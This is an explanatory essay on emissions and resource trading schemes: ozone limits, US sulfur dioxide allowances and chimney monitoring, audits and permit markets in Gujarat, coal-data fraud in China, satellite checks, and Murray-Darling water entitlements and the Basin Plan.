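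In November 2026 members discussed adding stations, especially in the Global South, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they couldn't agree on the terms for host countries. They also asked scientists to look further into HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22, because the amount in the air doesn't match what countries report.

### Slow healing

By 2021 world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen to 1.35 percent of its 1986 level, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*. The ozone layer responds much more slowly because the gases last for decades. In the 2022 scientific assessment, experts expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's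 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The hole was small in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes the large 2026 hole to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica, which trap the cold air in which chlorine destroys ozone. The hole could have been up to 2 million square miles larger that year if chlorine and bromine levels had been as high as in 2000.

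### The Kigali limits on HFCs

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, in the Rwandan capital, members agreed to limit these too. The Kigali Amendment uses the same consumption formula, but weights each gas by how much it warms the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the schedule:

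| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan and eight Middle Eastern countries | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Without the limits, HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by mid-November 2026.

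Funding may fall short. Earlier that month, members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. The treaty's technical experts had estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported, but the Secretariat calls the agreed sum adequate.

### Trading or cheap substitutes?

Tradable allowances probably made the phase-out cheaper because, as in the two-plant example, the companies that could switch most easily did so first. But trading can't explain why the phase-out succeeded, since countries that never let companies trade also phased out CFCs, and once the limit reached zero there was nothing left to trade. Progress has been slowest where substitutes are poor. For HFCs, the Secretariat lists asthma inhalers and fire extinguishers on aircraft among the hard cases.

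In 1987 many substitutes for CFCs weren't yet on sale. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986. A company had little reason to develop a more expensive refrigerant while customers could still buy the old one. A falling limit on CFCs guaranteed a market for substitutes. Electronics firms also found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. As substitutes became available, the limits became easier to tighten, which led to more substitutes.

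Low cost also made cheating less tempting, though not everywhere. For the Chinese foam makers, CFC-11 was still cheaper than the legal alternatives years after the ban.

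## Sulfur dioxide trading and emissions monitoring from 1990

Unlike CFCs, sulfur dioxide is fairly easy to measure where it is emitted. In the 1980s, most US emissions came from the chimneys of coal-fired power stations, which were few enough and large enough to have their own measuring equipment.

Sulfur dioxide forms sulfuric acid in the air and falls as acid rain, which was damaging lakes and forests. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) point out in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that earlier regulation had largely caused the problem. Rules from the 1970s limited pollution near the ground, so power companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high. The local air improved, but the acid came down tens or hundreds of miles away.

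In 1990 Congress capped sulfur dioxide emissions from power stations and let their owners trade allowances, each permitting the emission of one short ton (2,000 pounds). President George H. W. Bush had proposed the plan, and it passed the Senate 89 to 11.

### The cap and the shares

The law aimed to cut national emissions to 10 million tons a year below their 1980 level. The target was large enough to win over environmental groups and honour a campaign pledge by Bush, and analysts expected cuts to become much more expensive beyond roughly that point. Congress didn't set it by comparing benefits with costs, because nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different cuts.

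The programme began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units, almost all east of the Mississippi. (A unit is a boiler with its generator, and a power station may have several.) In 2000 it expanded to about 3,200 units under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half of what power stations had emitted in 1980.

Each unit received free allowances based on its past fuel use, usually its average for 1985 to 1987. The government multiplied this baseline, measured in millions of British thermal units (Btu) of heat, by a standard emission rate. For one group of rebuilt units, the formula in the U.S. Code is the baseline times 1.20 pounds, divided by 2,000 to convert pounds into tons. Most large units received allowances at a rate of 2.5 pounds per million Btu in the first phase and about 1.2 pounds from 2000.

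Suppose a unit burns coal with 40 million million-Btu of heat a year:

| | Pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu | Tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from high-sulfur coal, no controls | 5 | 100,000 |
| Free allowances, 1995–1999 | 2.5 | 50,000 |
| Free allowances from 2000 | 1.2 | 24,000 |
| Emissions from low-sulfur Wyoming coal | 0.8 | 16,000 |

If the owner keeps burning high-sulfur coal, he has to buy 50,000 allowances a year in the first phase. If he switches to Wyoming coal, he has 34,000 to spare and can sell them or bank them for later years. He could also install a scrubber, a device that washes most of the sulfur dioxide out of the smoke.

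The government held back a little under 3 percent of the allowances for a yearly auction and returned the money to the units from which it had withheld them. The auction gave newcomers a place to buy allowances and produced a public price from 1993, before much private trading had begun. Selling all the allowances instead of giving most of them away would have raised money to reduce other taxes, but the power companies would have fought it. Congress also expected the value of the free allowances to reach customers, since state regulators set electricity prices according to cost.

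Once a year the owner surrenders allowances to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the U.S. Code, an owner who falls short owes $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation and payable "without demand", and forfeits the same number of the next year's allowances. The Federal Register (2025) lists the 2026 penalty as $5,200 a ton. If a unit emits 100 tons too many in 2026, its owner therefore owes $520,000 and starts 2027 with 100 fewer allowances.

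The fine for excess sulfur dioxide has always been well above the price of an allowance, even when that price briefly passed $1,200 in 2005. As long as the EPA learns about every ton, the fine only has to exceed that price to deter cheating. In the fishery where inspectors caught one cheat in ten, the fine had to be more than ten times the gain from cheating. Schmalensee and Stavins put compliance with the sulfur dioxide program at nearly 100 percent.

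### A meter in every chimney

A chimney monitor measures a plant's emissions, just as a water meter measures how much a farm pumps. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that accurate measurement is necessary for allowances to be "consistently valued". If one plant's monitor reads 10 percent low, its owner can emit 11 percent more than his allowances permit, which gives him an unfair advantage over everyone he trades with.

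The equipment measures the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the chimney and the volume of gas flowing through it, at least once every 15 minutes. A computer averages the readings for each hour and calculates

pounds per hour = 0.000000166 × C × Q

where C is the concentration in parts per million and Q is the flow in cubic feet per hour. At 500 parts per million and 60 million cubic feet, the unit is emitting about 4,980 pounds, or 2.5 tons, an hour. The owner sends the hourly figures to the EPA every quarter.

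Technicians check the monitor every day with gas of a known concentration, and once or twice a year they compare it with a separate instrument. If the monitor averages 500 when the other instrument averages 520, the owner must multiply later readings by 1.04. If the monitor reads too high, the owner may not adjust the readings down, so he has a reason to fix it.

Monitors also break down, and an owner might be tempted to let one break on a day when his scrubber isn't working. The law deals with this by treating a unit without satisfactory data as if it had no pollution controls. The detailed rules, in eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, become harsher as more data go missing:

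| Share of hours with valid data | Length of the gap | Concentration the owner must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 95% or more | Longer | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average above if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after |
| 90% to 95% | Longer | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average above if higher |
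| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the unit could produce |

Suppose a unit usually emits at 100 parts per million but reached 900 for an hour last week. If its monitor works only 85 percent of the time, every missing hour counts as 900, and the owner needs nine times as many allowances for that hour as for a usual one. The owner can use a lower figure by proving that the scrubber was working.

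The rules are lenient about short gaps. The owner of a reliable monitor could switch it off for one dirty afternoon and fill the gap with readings from the cleaner hours before and after. But he couldn't do this often, because missing more than 438 hours in a year of continuous running would bring the monitor below 95 percent availability and put him under stricter rules. According to EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021), the substitute values most likely to overstate emissions make up 0.2 percent or less of the sulfur dioxide data.

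Substitution rules can still matter at a single plant. Reported emissions from the Limestone power station in Texas nearly quadrupled in 2025, from about 4,500 tons to 17,000. Its owner, NRG Energy, said that a monitor had broken down and the substitution rules had inflated the figure (Reilly 2026, *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*). If so, the rules may have added as much as 12,500 tons, more than a tenth of that year's national increase in coal plants' emissions, which rose from 597,000 tons to 705,000. EPA's *Latest Emission Comparisons & Pollution Controls* had reported a 7 percent fall in power plants' emissions the year before.

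Most of the increase was probably real, because coal plants also generated 13 percent more electricity. *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump’s Free Pass to Pollute*, from the campaign group NRDC, argues that some owners also neglected their scrubbers or turned them off. It cites a rise of about 7 percent in sulfur dioxide per unit of coal power, though Reilly's figures imply only 4 or 5 percent. Broken monitors could account for part of this rise. Overstating emissions protects the cap but makes the records less useful for tracking actual pollution.

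The records have also become harder for outsiders to use. The EPA used to post a spreadsheet of each plant's emissions about every three months, but Reilly reports that it has stopped without explanation. The figures are still in a public database, and he extracted them with help from a former EPA employee.

### Cheaper coal by rail

Between 1990 and 2004, power stations' sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 36 percent, from 15.9 million tons to 10.2 million, although coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Emissions in 2004 could legally exceed the 8.95 million ton cap because owners had cut more than required in the early years and banked the spare allowances. Emissions fell to 8.95 million tons in 2007 and 5.1 million in 2010.

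Part of the reduction in emissions came from cheaper rail freight. Until the late 1970s, a federal commission set railway freight rates. Congress then let railways set their own, and the cost of hauling low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power stations fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Many plants switched to this coal before the programme began. A team led by the economist Denny Ellerman attributed about a third of the early reduction to the railways and two-thirds to the programme.

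About half of the programme's 263 original units complied mainly by switching to low-sulfur coal or mixing it in, and they accounted for 59 percent of the reductions. About 10 percent of units installed scrubbers, which accounted for another 28 percent. When damaged track disrupted deliveries of low-sulfur coal from Wyoming in 2005, some companies went back to eastern coal, which helped push up the price of allowances.

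Estimates of how much trading saved range from 15 to 90 percent of the cost of conventional regulation. The range is wide mainly because conventional regulation could mean several things. A rule forcing every plant to install a scrubber would have been extremely expensive, because many plants could comply more cheaply by switching to lower-sulfur coal. A uniform limit on emissions per unit of fuel would also have let them switch, so trading saves much less compared with that kind of rule. In 2000 Curtis Carlson and colleagues estimated that trading would eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform limit, but found that companies had achieved little of that saving in the first two years.

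Costs stayed above the minimum for several reasons. Congress rewarded early scrubbers to protect miners of high-sulfur coal, and some state regulators discouraged utilities from trading. Many companies also didn't know what cutting another ton would cost them, so they couldn't trade sensibly.

The cap eventually stopped limiting emissions. An allowance sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction, after court rulings and new state limits had removed most of the demand. In 2025, coal plants emitted 705,000 tons of sulfur dioxide, less than 8 percent of the cap, mainly because of stricter rules on individual states and plants, cheap natural gas and the closure of old plants. Plants must still monitor their emissions and surrender allowances.

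### The benefits nobody expected

Around 1990, some studies predicted that the programme's benefits would about equal its costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Lakes and forests gained less than people had hoped, since acidified water and soil recover slowly. More than 95 percent of the estimated benefit came from human health. Sulfur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe deep into their lungs, and during the 1990s researchers found strong evidence that these particles kill people.

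These figures imply that the cap was much too high. Even if the programme had prevented 10 million tons a year, the lower estimate works out at $5,900 a ton. For most of the first decade, owners could buy the right to emit a ton for less than $200. European ministers set catch limits above the scientific advice, but Congress had no comparable advice in 1990. Its mistake was to fix the cap in law without giving the EPA power to tighten it when better evidence became available.

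Critics worried more about where the pollution would end up than about the total, as with the town near plant B in the earlier example. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that no significant "hot spots" appeared, partly because the biggest, dirtiest plants could often cut emissions most cheaply. Plants with allowances also still had to meet local air standards, since the law kept every other pollution rule in force.

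But trading can do harm without creating a hot spot. In 2018 Ron Chan and colleagues compared actual emissions in 2002 with a case in which each unit emitted only what its own allowances covered, including those it drew from its bank. Trading had moved emissions from the West to the East, where more people breathed them, which raised health damage by more than $2 billion that year. They also estimated that trading saved a little over $200 million compared with a uniform limit. The two figures come from different comparisons, and the health estimate depends on how one values a death, but these caveats are unlikely to account for a tenfold gap. The cap still saved many lives, but it would have saved more if a plant upwind of a large city had needed, for example, two allowances per ton, which is close to what Crocker wanted in 1966.

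### Auditors in Gujarat

American power companies were large and regulators already watched them closely, so their compliance is weak evidence that permits would work elsewhere. Dolšak's chapter in Cole and Ostrom notes that data problems have hampered enforcement in other permit markets. An earlier market for smoke particles in Chile had to limit boiler capacity because officials couldn't measure the boilers' emissions. Factories received no credit for filtering their smoke, so the market gave them no incentive to do it.

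The best evidence on monitoring comes from experiments in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they chose and paid themselves. An audit was supposed to include three visits and a set of laboratory tests. But factories could buy a report for as little as $200, often less than the tests alone would have cost, so some auditors were evidently making up the numbers.

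Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution control board. They randomly chose half of the 473 eligible factories in two regions, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a flat fee from a common pool. An independent agency then repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

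Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report, and the readings they reported were 50 to 70 percent higher. Many auditors worked for factories in both groups, and the same auditor was more honest where the factory wasn't paying him, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

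The factories in the chosen group then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest made the largest cuts, presumably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the random assignment, the repeat tests or the pay.

### The market in Surat

In 2019 the same board opened the world's first market in particulate emissions, in the textile city of Surat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers and the board ran the market as a randomised trial. All 318 coal-burning factories in the sample had to install continuous monitors. The researchers assigned 162 to the market and left 156 under the old rules, which limited the concentration of particles in the smoke.

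Each permit covered one kilogram of particles and expired after four to six weeks, so factories couldn't bank them. The board gave out 80 percent free and auctioned the rest. It promised to buy permits back at 5 rupees and to sell as many as anyone wanted at 100. A factory that ended the period short of permits paid 200 rupees from its deposit for each missing kilogram.

The board used this penalty in the first period, when one factory emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456. The factory also failed to pay its deposit, so the board closed it for two weeks and fined it 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

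Factories in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time, while only 66 percent had met the old limits before it began. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a factory can always meet the permit requirement by buying more permits. If too many had bought at the ceiling price, total emissions would have gone well over the cap. But the market price never rose above about 16 rupees, and emissions exceeded the cap by at most 3 percent in any period.

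Emissions were also 20 to 30 percent lower than in the other group, according to the paper's summary, or about 16 to 27 percent when the logarithmic estimates are converted exactly. Part of the difference came from a tighter limit rather than from trading. The board had meant the cap to match the old rules, but it turned out to be stricter. After seeing how cheap the permits were, the board lowered the cap in steps from 280 tons a month to 170. To isolate the effect of trading, the researchers used 8,433 bids to work out each factory's abatement costs, and estimated that the market cut those costs by 11 percent for the same emissions.

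In an earlier trial, the monitors alone had no effect on pollution. Indian law allowed penalties only on the basis of samples that an inspector had taken in person, so a factory could not be penalized for high monitor readings. In the market, the readings determined how many permits the factory had to buy.

Surat also copied the American practice of filling gaps in the data with unfavourable values, and factories in the market reported more of their data than those outside it. The rule caused a problem once, when the market reopened after the first COVID-19 lockdown. Many factories were still closed and sending no readings, so the system recorded high emissions for them. The board gave them extra permits to cover these emissions. Without those permits, 37 factories would have been out of compliance in that period for pollution they hadn't produced.

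Missing readings also leave some doubt about the size of the effect, because factories outside the market had less reason to keep their monitors running. The researchers filled the gaps in several ways, and emissions in the market group were lower each time.

In a research brief, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues calculate that extending the market to all 906 factories in Surat that burn solid fuel would bring benefits at least 25 times its costs. Gujarat has started on a second market in Ahmedabad, and Maharashtra is developing one for sulfur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*. The Wire's *Pollution Markets May Hold Promise but Regulatory Mechanisms Remain Crucial in India* argues that such markets can't yet replace ordinary limits and penalties, partly because older factories pollute more than newer ones. These differences can make trading more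 useful, since newer factories may be able to cut more cheaply. But if an old factory buys permits, its neighbours may still want an ordinary limit on its smoke.

### Invented coal samples in China

China opened its national carbon market in 2021, starting with about 2,000 power companies. Most calculated their emissions from the amount of coal they burned and laboratory tests of its carbon content. A plant without tests had to assume 33.56 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule of heat, though ordinary coal contains about 27. Like the American rule for broken monitors, this high default was supposed to penalize companies for missing data.

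It also made false data valuable. Suppose a plant burns coal with 50 million gigajoules of heat a year. Using the assumed value, it reports about 6.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. With a test result of 27, it reports 4.9 million. At 50 yuan a tonne, the difference is worth about 60 million yuan, while the maximum fine for false reporting was 30,000 yuan.

In 2021 the environment ministry said a company in Inner Mongolia had altered its coal test reports. The following March it publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of failings that included forged reports and fake coal samples. Power companies had hired such firms to prepare or check their data, much as Gujarat's factories hired their auditors. The ministry lowered the assumed carbon content to 30.85, which reduced the reward for forgery but also the incentive to test. New regulations in 2024 raised the fine for false data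 to at least 500,000 yuan, or five to ten times the illegal gain if the gain was large enough.

Chimney monitors don't rule out this kind of fraud either. Valerie Karplus and colleagues studied Chinese coal plants that had to meet stricter sulfur dioxide limits from July 2014. The plants' monitors showed concentrations falling by about 14 percent, and satellite measurements broadly agreed. But in the regions with the toughest limits, satellite measurements didn't confirm the large falls shown by the monitors. Some plants there probably reported concentrations that met the limits when their actual concentrations didn't.

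### Checking from space

Satellites measure sulfur dioxide by the sunlight it absorbs. A single image of a power station is noisy, so researchers rotate a year or more of images to align the wind direction, then combine them to make the plume stand out from the background. If the plume contains 20 tons of sulfur dioxide and the gas lasts about six hours in the air, the station must be emitting about 80 tons a day, or 29,000 a year.

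In 2016 Chris McLinden and colleagues used this method to find nearly 40 large sources that were missing from the world's emission inventories and accounted for 6 to 12 percent of all human emissions of sulfur dioxide. A satellite can often pick out a single smelter or power station, whereas the two ground stations that detected China's CFC-11 could narrow the source only to a region.

The satellite instrument that McLinden's team used could reliably detect only sources emitting more than roughly 30,000 tons a year. The dirtiest American coal plant in 2025, near St. Louis, emitted 38,300 tons, but the average for the country's roughly 210 coal plants was about 3,400. Newer instruments can detect smaller plumes, though an estimate for one plant may still be wrong by a third or more. Satellite data could therefore reveal that a large plant had reported almost none of its emissions, but couldn't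 show whether a typical plant had exceeded its allowances by 5 percent.

Carbon dioxide is even harder to measure by satellite, because the air already contains so much that even a big power station raises the concentration above it only slightly. Ray Nassar and colleagues showed in 2017 that it can be done, with estimates for several American plants that came within 17 percent of the daily emissions the plants had reported. They could test the method there because American law also requires these plants to report their carbon dioxide emissions. But the satellite seldom passed close enough to a plant in clear weather, so it provided figures for only a few days rather than a yearly total. Methane is easier to trace. Commercial satellites can now locate a large leak to within tens of metres, which is often precise enough to identify a single well or landfill.

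Satellites can also reveal whether polluters cheat by timing their emissions to avoid monitoring. Many American air-quality monitors ran only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. Eric Zou compared satellite readings on monitored and unmonitored days and found in 2021 that the air was significantly worse when the monitors were off.

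## Water entitlements in the Murray-Darling Basin from 1995

Irrigators on Australia's largest river system can't know how much water they will get because it depends on the rain, whereas American power companies know years ahead how many sulfur dioxide allowances they will receive. The Murray-Darling Basin covers more than a million square kilometres across four states. It contains 40 percent of the country's farms, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a 2026 review.

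For most of the twentieth century, each state managed its own part of the rivers and used cheap water to attract settlers. Water licences came with the land. Officials issued licences for more water than the rivers could supply, which economists call over-allocation. Nobody ran short because many farmers used their licences only in droughts or not at all.

In 1991 toxic algae spread along about 1,000 kilometres of the Darling. A 1995 audit for the governments found that irrigators and towns were taking 8 percent more water than six years earlier. Existing licences allowed them to take almost another 15 percent.

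### The 1995 Cap

The governments agreed on a limit that year and named it the Cap. As the Bureau of Meteorology's *National Water Account 2015* describes it, the Cap aims to hold each year's diversions to what users would have taken at the 1993–94 level of development. That means the dams, pumps and irrigated fields of 1993–94, but with the current year's weather. A computer model therefore calculates the limit for most valleys after the year is over. If the model gives 900 gigalitres and the valley took 950, the valley goes 50 gigalitres into debt and has to make it up later. (A gigalitre is a billion litres, or 1,000 megalitres.)

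The states didn't formalise the rules until 2000, according to the *Water Audit Monitoring Report 2004/05* (2006). The Cap also excluded groundwater, so an irrigator who ran short of river water could drill a bore, which in some places draws water from the same river through the ground.

Changing the model used to calculate a limit can change the limit. The Australia Institute's *Owing down the river* (2020) argues that this happened on the Barwon-Darling, in the north of the Basin. The accounts showed irrigators there in debt from 1997 until 2011, when New South Wales adopted a new model. By 2020 they showed the irrigators 635 gigalitres in credit. The institute is a think tank that campaigns on water, and the newer model may simply be more accurate. But the river doesn't have 635 gigalitres to supply, so a credit that large would let irrigators exceed the yearly limit for a long time without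 breaking the Cap.

### Entitlements and allocations

In 1994 the states agreed to separate water rights from land. Previously, a farmer had to buy a farm to get its water. LSJ's *Water law in NSW* explains that a licence holder in New South Wales can now sell the licence, divide it, or sell only the water it yields.

The licence is a permanent entitlement to a share of the available water. The allocation is the amount the state credits to it in a particular year. New South Wales has two main classes of entitlement, and general-security holders get water only after high-security holders have received theirs. Suppose a valley has 200 gigalitres of high-security entitlements and 1,000 of general-security ones:

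| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Water available to irrigators | 1,150 GL | 290 GL |
| High-security allocation | 100% | 100% |
| General-security allocation | 95% | 9% |
| Water for a holder of 1,000 ML, high security | 1,000 ML | 1,000 ML |
| Water for a holder of 1,000 ML, general security | 950 ML | 90 ML |

In a dry year, a rice grower with general-security water can't grow much rice with 90 megalitres. If the price is $600 a megalitre, he can sell his allocation for $54,000 to an almond grower whose trees would otherwise die. He keeps the entitlement and gets a new allocation the next year. Australia's competition regulator has investigated how traders behave in this market.

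The general-security allocation can fall to nothing, as it did on the New South Wales Murray in 2018–19. In *Southern Discomfort*, Slattery and Campbell (2019) blamed this partly on the basin authority flooding a forest and draining the Menindee Lakes. They estimated that irrigators could otherwise have received allocations of 16 to 61 percent, but the range is so wide that the true effect is hard to judge.

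States also decide how much unused water irrigators may keep for the following year, which Australians call carryover. South Australia allows it only when the outlook is poor. Power FM reported that carryover would not be available in 2026–27 because the state expected to open the year with allocations above 50 percent.

Trade proved valuable in the long drought that began in the late 1990s. Mac Kirby and colleagues found in 2014 that irrigators' water use had fallen by about two-thirds, but the value of their crops had fallen by far less. High crop prices helped, as did moving water from rice to fruit and nuts.

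### Unused licences come into use

Trade also gave people a reason to sell water they had never used. Suppose a valley has 100 licences for 1,000 megalitres each, and 80 farmers use all their water while 20 use none, so farmers take 80,000 megalitres in total. As long as the licences belong to the land, a grazier with no crops gets nothing from his. Once he can sell it, a cotton grower will buy it and pump the full amount. If all 20 unused licences are sold this way, farmers take 100,000 megalitres, a quarter more.

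If the Cap holds the total at 80,000 megalitres, the state has to lower everyone's allocation to 80 percent of their entitlement. A farmer who always used his 1,000 megalitres now gets 800 and has to buy the other 200, possibly from a neighbour who never used his own water. People who were already irrigating therefore bear the cost of protecting the river.

A review of the first two years of permanent trade between states, led by the economist Mike Young, found that most of the water sold had previously gone unused. Iceland and Alaska had avoided this problem by basing fishing quotas on past catches. The Australian states could have cancelled unused licences before opening the market, but the holders had often paid fees on them for years and regarded them as insurance against drought.

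### The 2012 Basin Plan

The Parliament of Australia's *Regulatory framework for the Murray‑Darling Basin and water metering and monitoring* recounts that the drought led the federal government to take a larger role in what had been a state responsibility. The Water Act of 2007 required a plan for the whole Basin. One of the stated purposes of the 2012 plan was to set and enforce "environmentally sustainable limits" on surface water and groundwater (Australian Government, 2012).

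These sustainable diversion limits are long-term averages. For surface water, the plan lowered average use from 13,623 gigalitres a year to 10,873, a reduction of 2,750. The government bought entitlements from willing sellers and paid for water-saving works in return for part of the saving, rather than cutting every licence by a fifth. This avoided a fight over whether governments may reduce licences without paying, a question that has reached the High Court. A federal office now holds the recovered entitlements and uses their yearly allocations to water wetlands. The Murray–Darling Basin Authority's *2026 Murray–Darling Basin Plan Review* (2026) values the entitlements at $11 billion.

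The authority's first proposals, in 2010, had put the river's needs at 3,000 to 7,600 gigalitres a year. Irrigators in Griffith burned copies. South Australia, at the downstream end, later set up a royal commission under the barrister Bret Walker to examine how the figure had dropped to 2,750. A former official testified that the figure had to start with a 2. In 2019 Walker found that the authority had reached 2,750 by political compromise instead of using the best available science, which the Act required, and that the plan was unlawful and at least partly invalid. Richard Beasley, the commission's senior lawyer, repeated the charge in a report for the South Australian Government (2022) and called it "unarguable".

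The federal government had legal advice that the Act allowed it to consider social and economic effects. A royal commission can't strike down a plan, so the limits stayed in force. South Australia also gains from every extra gigalitre that reaches it. Still, the evidence about the number 2 is hard to reconcile with a limit based on the river's needs, and it resembles how European ministers treated advice on fish.

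Walker also criticised the authority for using weather records from 1895 to 2009 and leaving out forecasts of climate change. A drier climate cuts the river's water by a larger percentage than the irrigators'. Suppose 1,000 gigalitres flow into a river and irrigators take 500. If the inflow drops to 600 and irrigators take 400, they have lost 20 percent of their water and the river has lost 60 percent. The Inspector-General of Water Compliance's official inquiry, *Impact of lower inflows on state shares under the Murray–Darling Basin Agreement* (2020), found that inflows to the Murray had already fallen sharply over two decades. The Academy of Science wants governments to consider adjusting the limits for lower inflows.

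### Buybacks and efficiency works

Buying entitlements has usually cost the government less than half as much per megalitre as subsidising water-saving works. Rural politicians prefer the works, which keep farms irrigating, and from 2015 to 2023 the law limited government purchases to 1,500 gigalitres.

Irrigation upgrades save some water that would have seeped back to the river anyway. Suppose a farmer diverts 100 megalitres. His crops use 60 and the other 40 leak away, but half the leak returns to the river, so the river loses 80. After an upgrade, he can grow the same crops with 70 megalitres, of which only 10 leak, so he saves 30. If he gives 15 of those to the environment and uses the other 15 to plant more, he diverts 85. His crops use about 73, about 6 seep back, and the river loses about 79. The river therefore gains only about 1 of the 15 megalitres the government paid for.

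How much this matters depends on how much of the leaked water used to return to the rivers. A 2018 study for the basin authority estimated the total loss of return flows at about 120 gigalitres a year. In 2019, John Williams and Quentin Grafton argued that the loss could be several times larger. Return flows are measured directly in few places, so the dispute is hard to settle.

Irrigators have a serious case against buybacks. Cotton Australia, a growers' association, calculates that a megalitre of water grows about $1,000 worth of cotton, so buying 45 gigalitres removes up to $45 million of crops a year (Kelly 2026, *Cotton Australia sounds alarm over 45 GL water buyback*). The seller receives a payment, but the contractor who picked his cotton doesn't. Plant workers are in much the same position when a fishing port loses its quota. The farmers who stay also have fewer neighbours to share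 the upkeep of the irrigation channels. Rob Houghton, a grower in Leeton, told Kelly that local farms had spent heavily on automated irrigation and couldn't afford to leave it idle.

Farmers also doubt that more water always helps. The National Farmers' Federation's *Basin Review shows smarter management, not simply 'adding water' is the answer* cites other causes of poor river health. These causes include introduced carp and barriers to fish, which more water won't remove. But fish and wetlands also need water, and Kelly reports that scientists have rated the lower Murray as critically endangered.

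### Theft and missing meters

In July 2017 the television programme *Four Corners* reported that irrigators on the Barwon-Darling had tampered with meters and pumped water when the rules didn't allow it. The Senate opened an inquiry into the alleged theft and into monitoring and compliance across the Basin, "or lack thereof", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*. Ken Matthews, who investigated for New South Wales, called the state's enforcement ineffectual. A court later fined one grower about $190,000 for pumping during an embargo and while his meters weren't working.

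Many irrigators had no meter. The basin authority estimated that year that meters covered only between a quarter and a half of the surface water taken in the northern Basin. Officials estimated the rest from measures such as the area of crops or the hours a pump had run.

New South Wales set up a separate regulator and required accurate, tamper-proof meters, starting with the largest pumps in December 2020. It gave smaller users later deadlines and postponed some of them. Some northern farms catch floodwater as it spreads over their land, before it reaches any pump. The state began licensing this only in 2022, and measuring it requires surveying each farm dam and installing a water-level sensor.

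The Australian standard allows a meter in the field to be wrong by up to 5 percent. Random errors would largely cancel out across thousands of meters. But if every meter read 5 percent low, irrigators could exceed the limit by over 500 gigalitres a year without anyone recording it.

The federal government created the office of Inspector-General of Water Compliance after the 2017 failures, according to the New England Times' *Water watchdog pushes for Basin overhaul* (2026). Troy Grant, who holds the office, publishes report cards on metering. In the same article, he listed them among the work that has repeatedly found weak rules and delayed commitments. Metering has improved since 2017, but his findings suggest that the states have not finished improving it.

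### A higher limit for promised projects

The Basin Plan's Sustainable Diversion Limit Adjustment Mechanism let governments recover less water if they built works that achieved the same environmental benefit with less water. Suppose operators must release 100 gigalitres from a dam to lift a river over its banks and flood a red gum forest. With a gate and some low levees, they might flood the same trees with 30 gigalitres, saving 70.

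To calculate the credit, the authority modelled the rivers with the full 2,750 gigalitres recovered and scored how often wetlands along each stretch got the floods they needed. It then added the proposed projects to the model and reduced the recovery as far as it could while keeping the scores equivalent. The scores cover only what the model includes. A pool behind a levee waters trees but, unlike a natural flood, doesn't connect the river to its floodplain for fish.

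In 2017 the authority credited 36 projects with 605 gigalitres a year. The plan limited any net adjustment to 5 percent of the total limit, about 543 gigalitres, so using the whole credit also depended on recovering at least 62 gigalitres through separate efficiency schemes. Parliament let the change stand in 2018. Most of the projects existed only on paper, and the states had until June 2024 to finish them. A review of the northern rivers had also lowered the target by 70 gigalitres:

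| | Water to recover, GL a year |
|---|---|
| Basin Plan, 2012 | 2,750 |
| After the northern review | 2,680 |
| After the 605 GL credit | 2,075 |
| If the projects fall 265 GL short | 2,340 |

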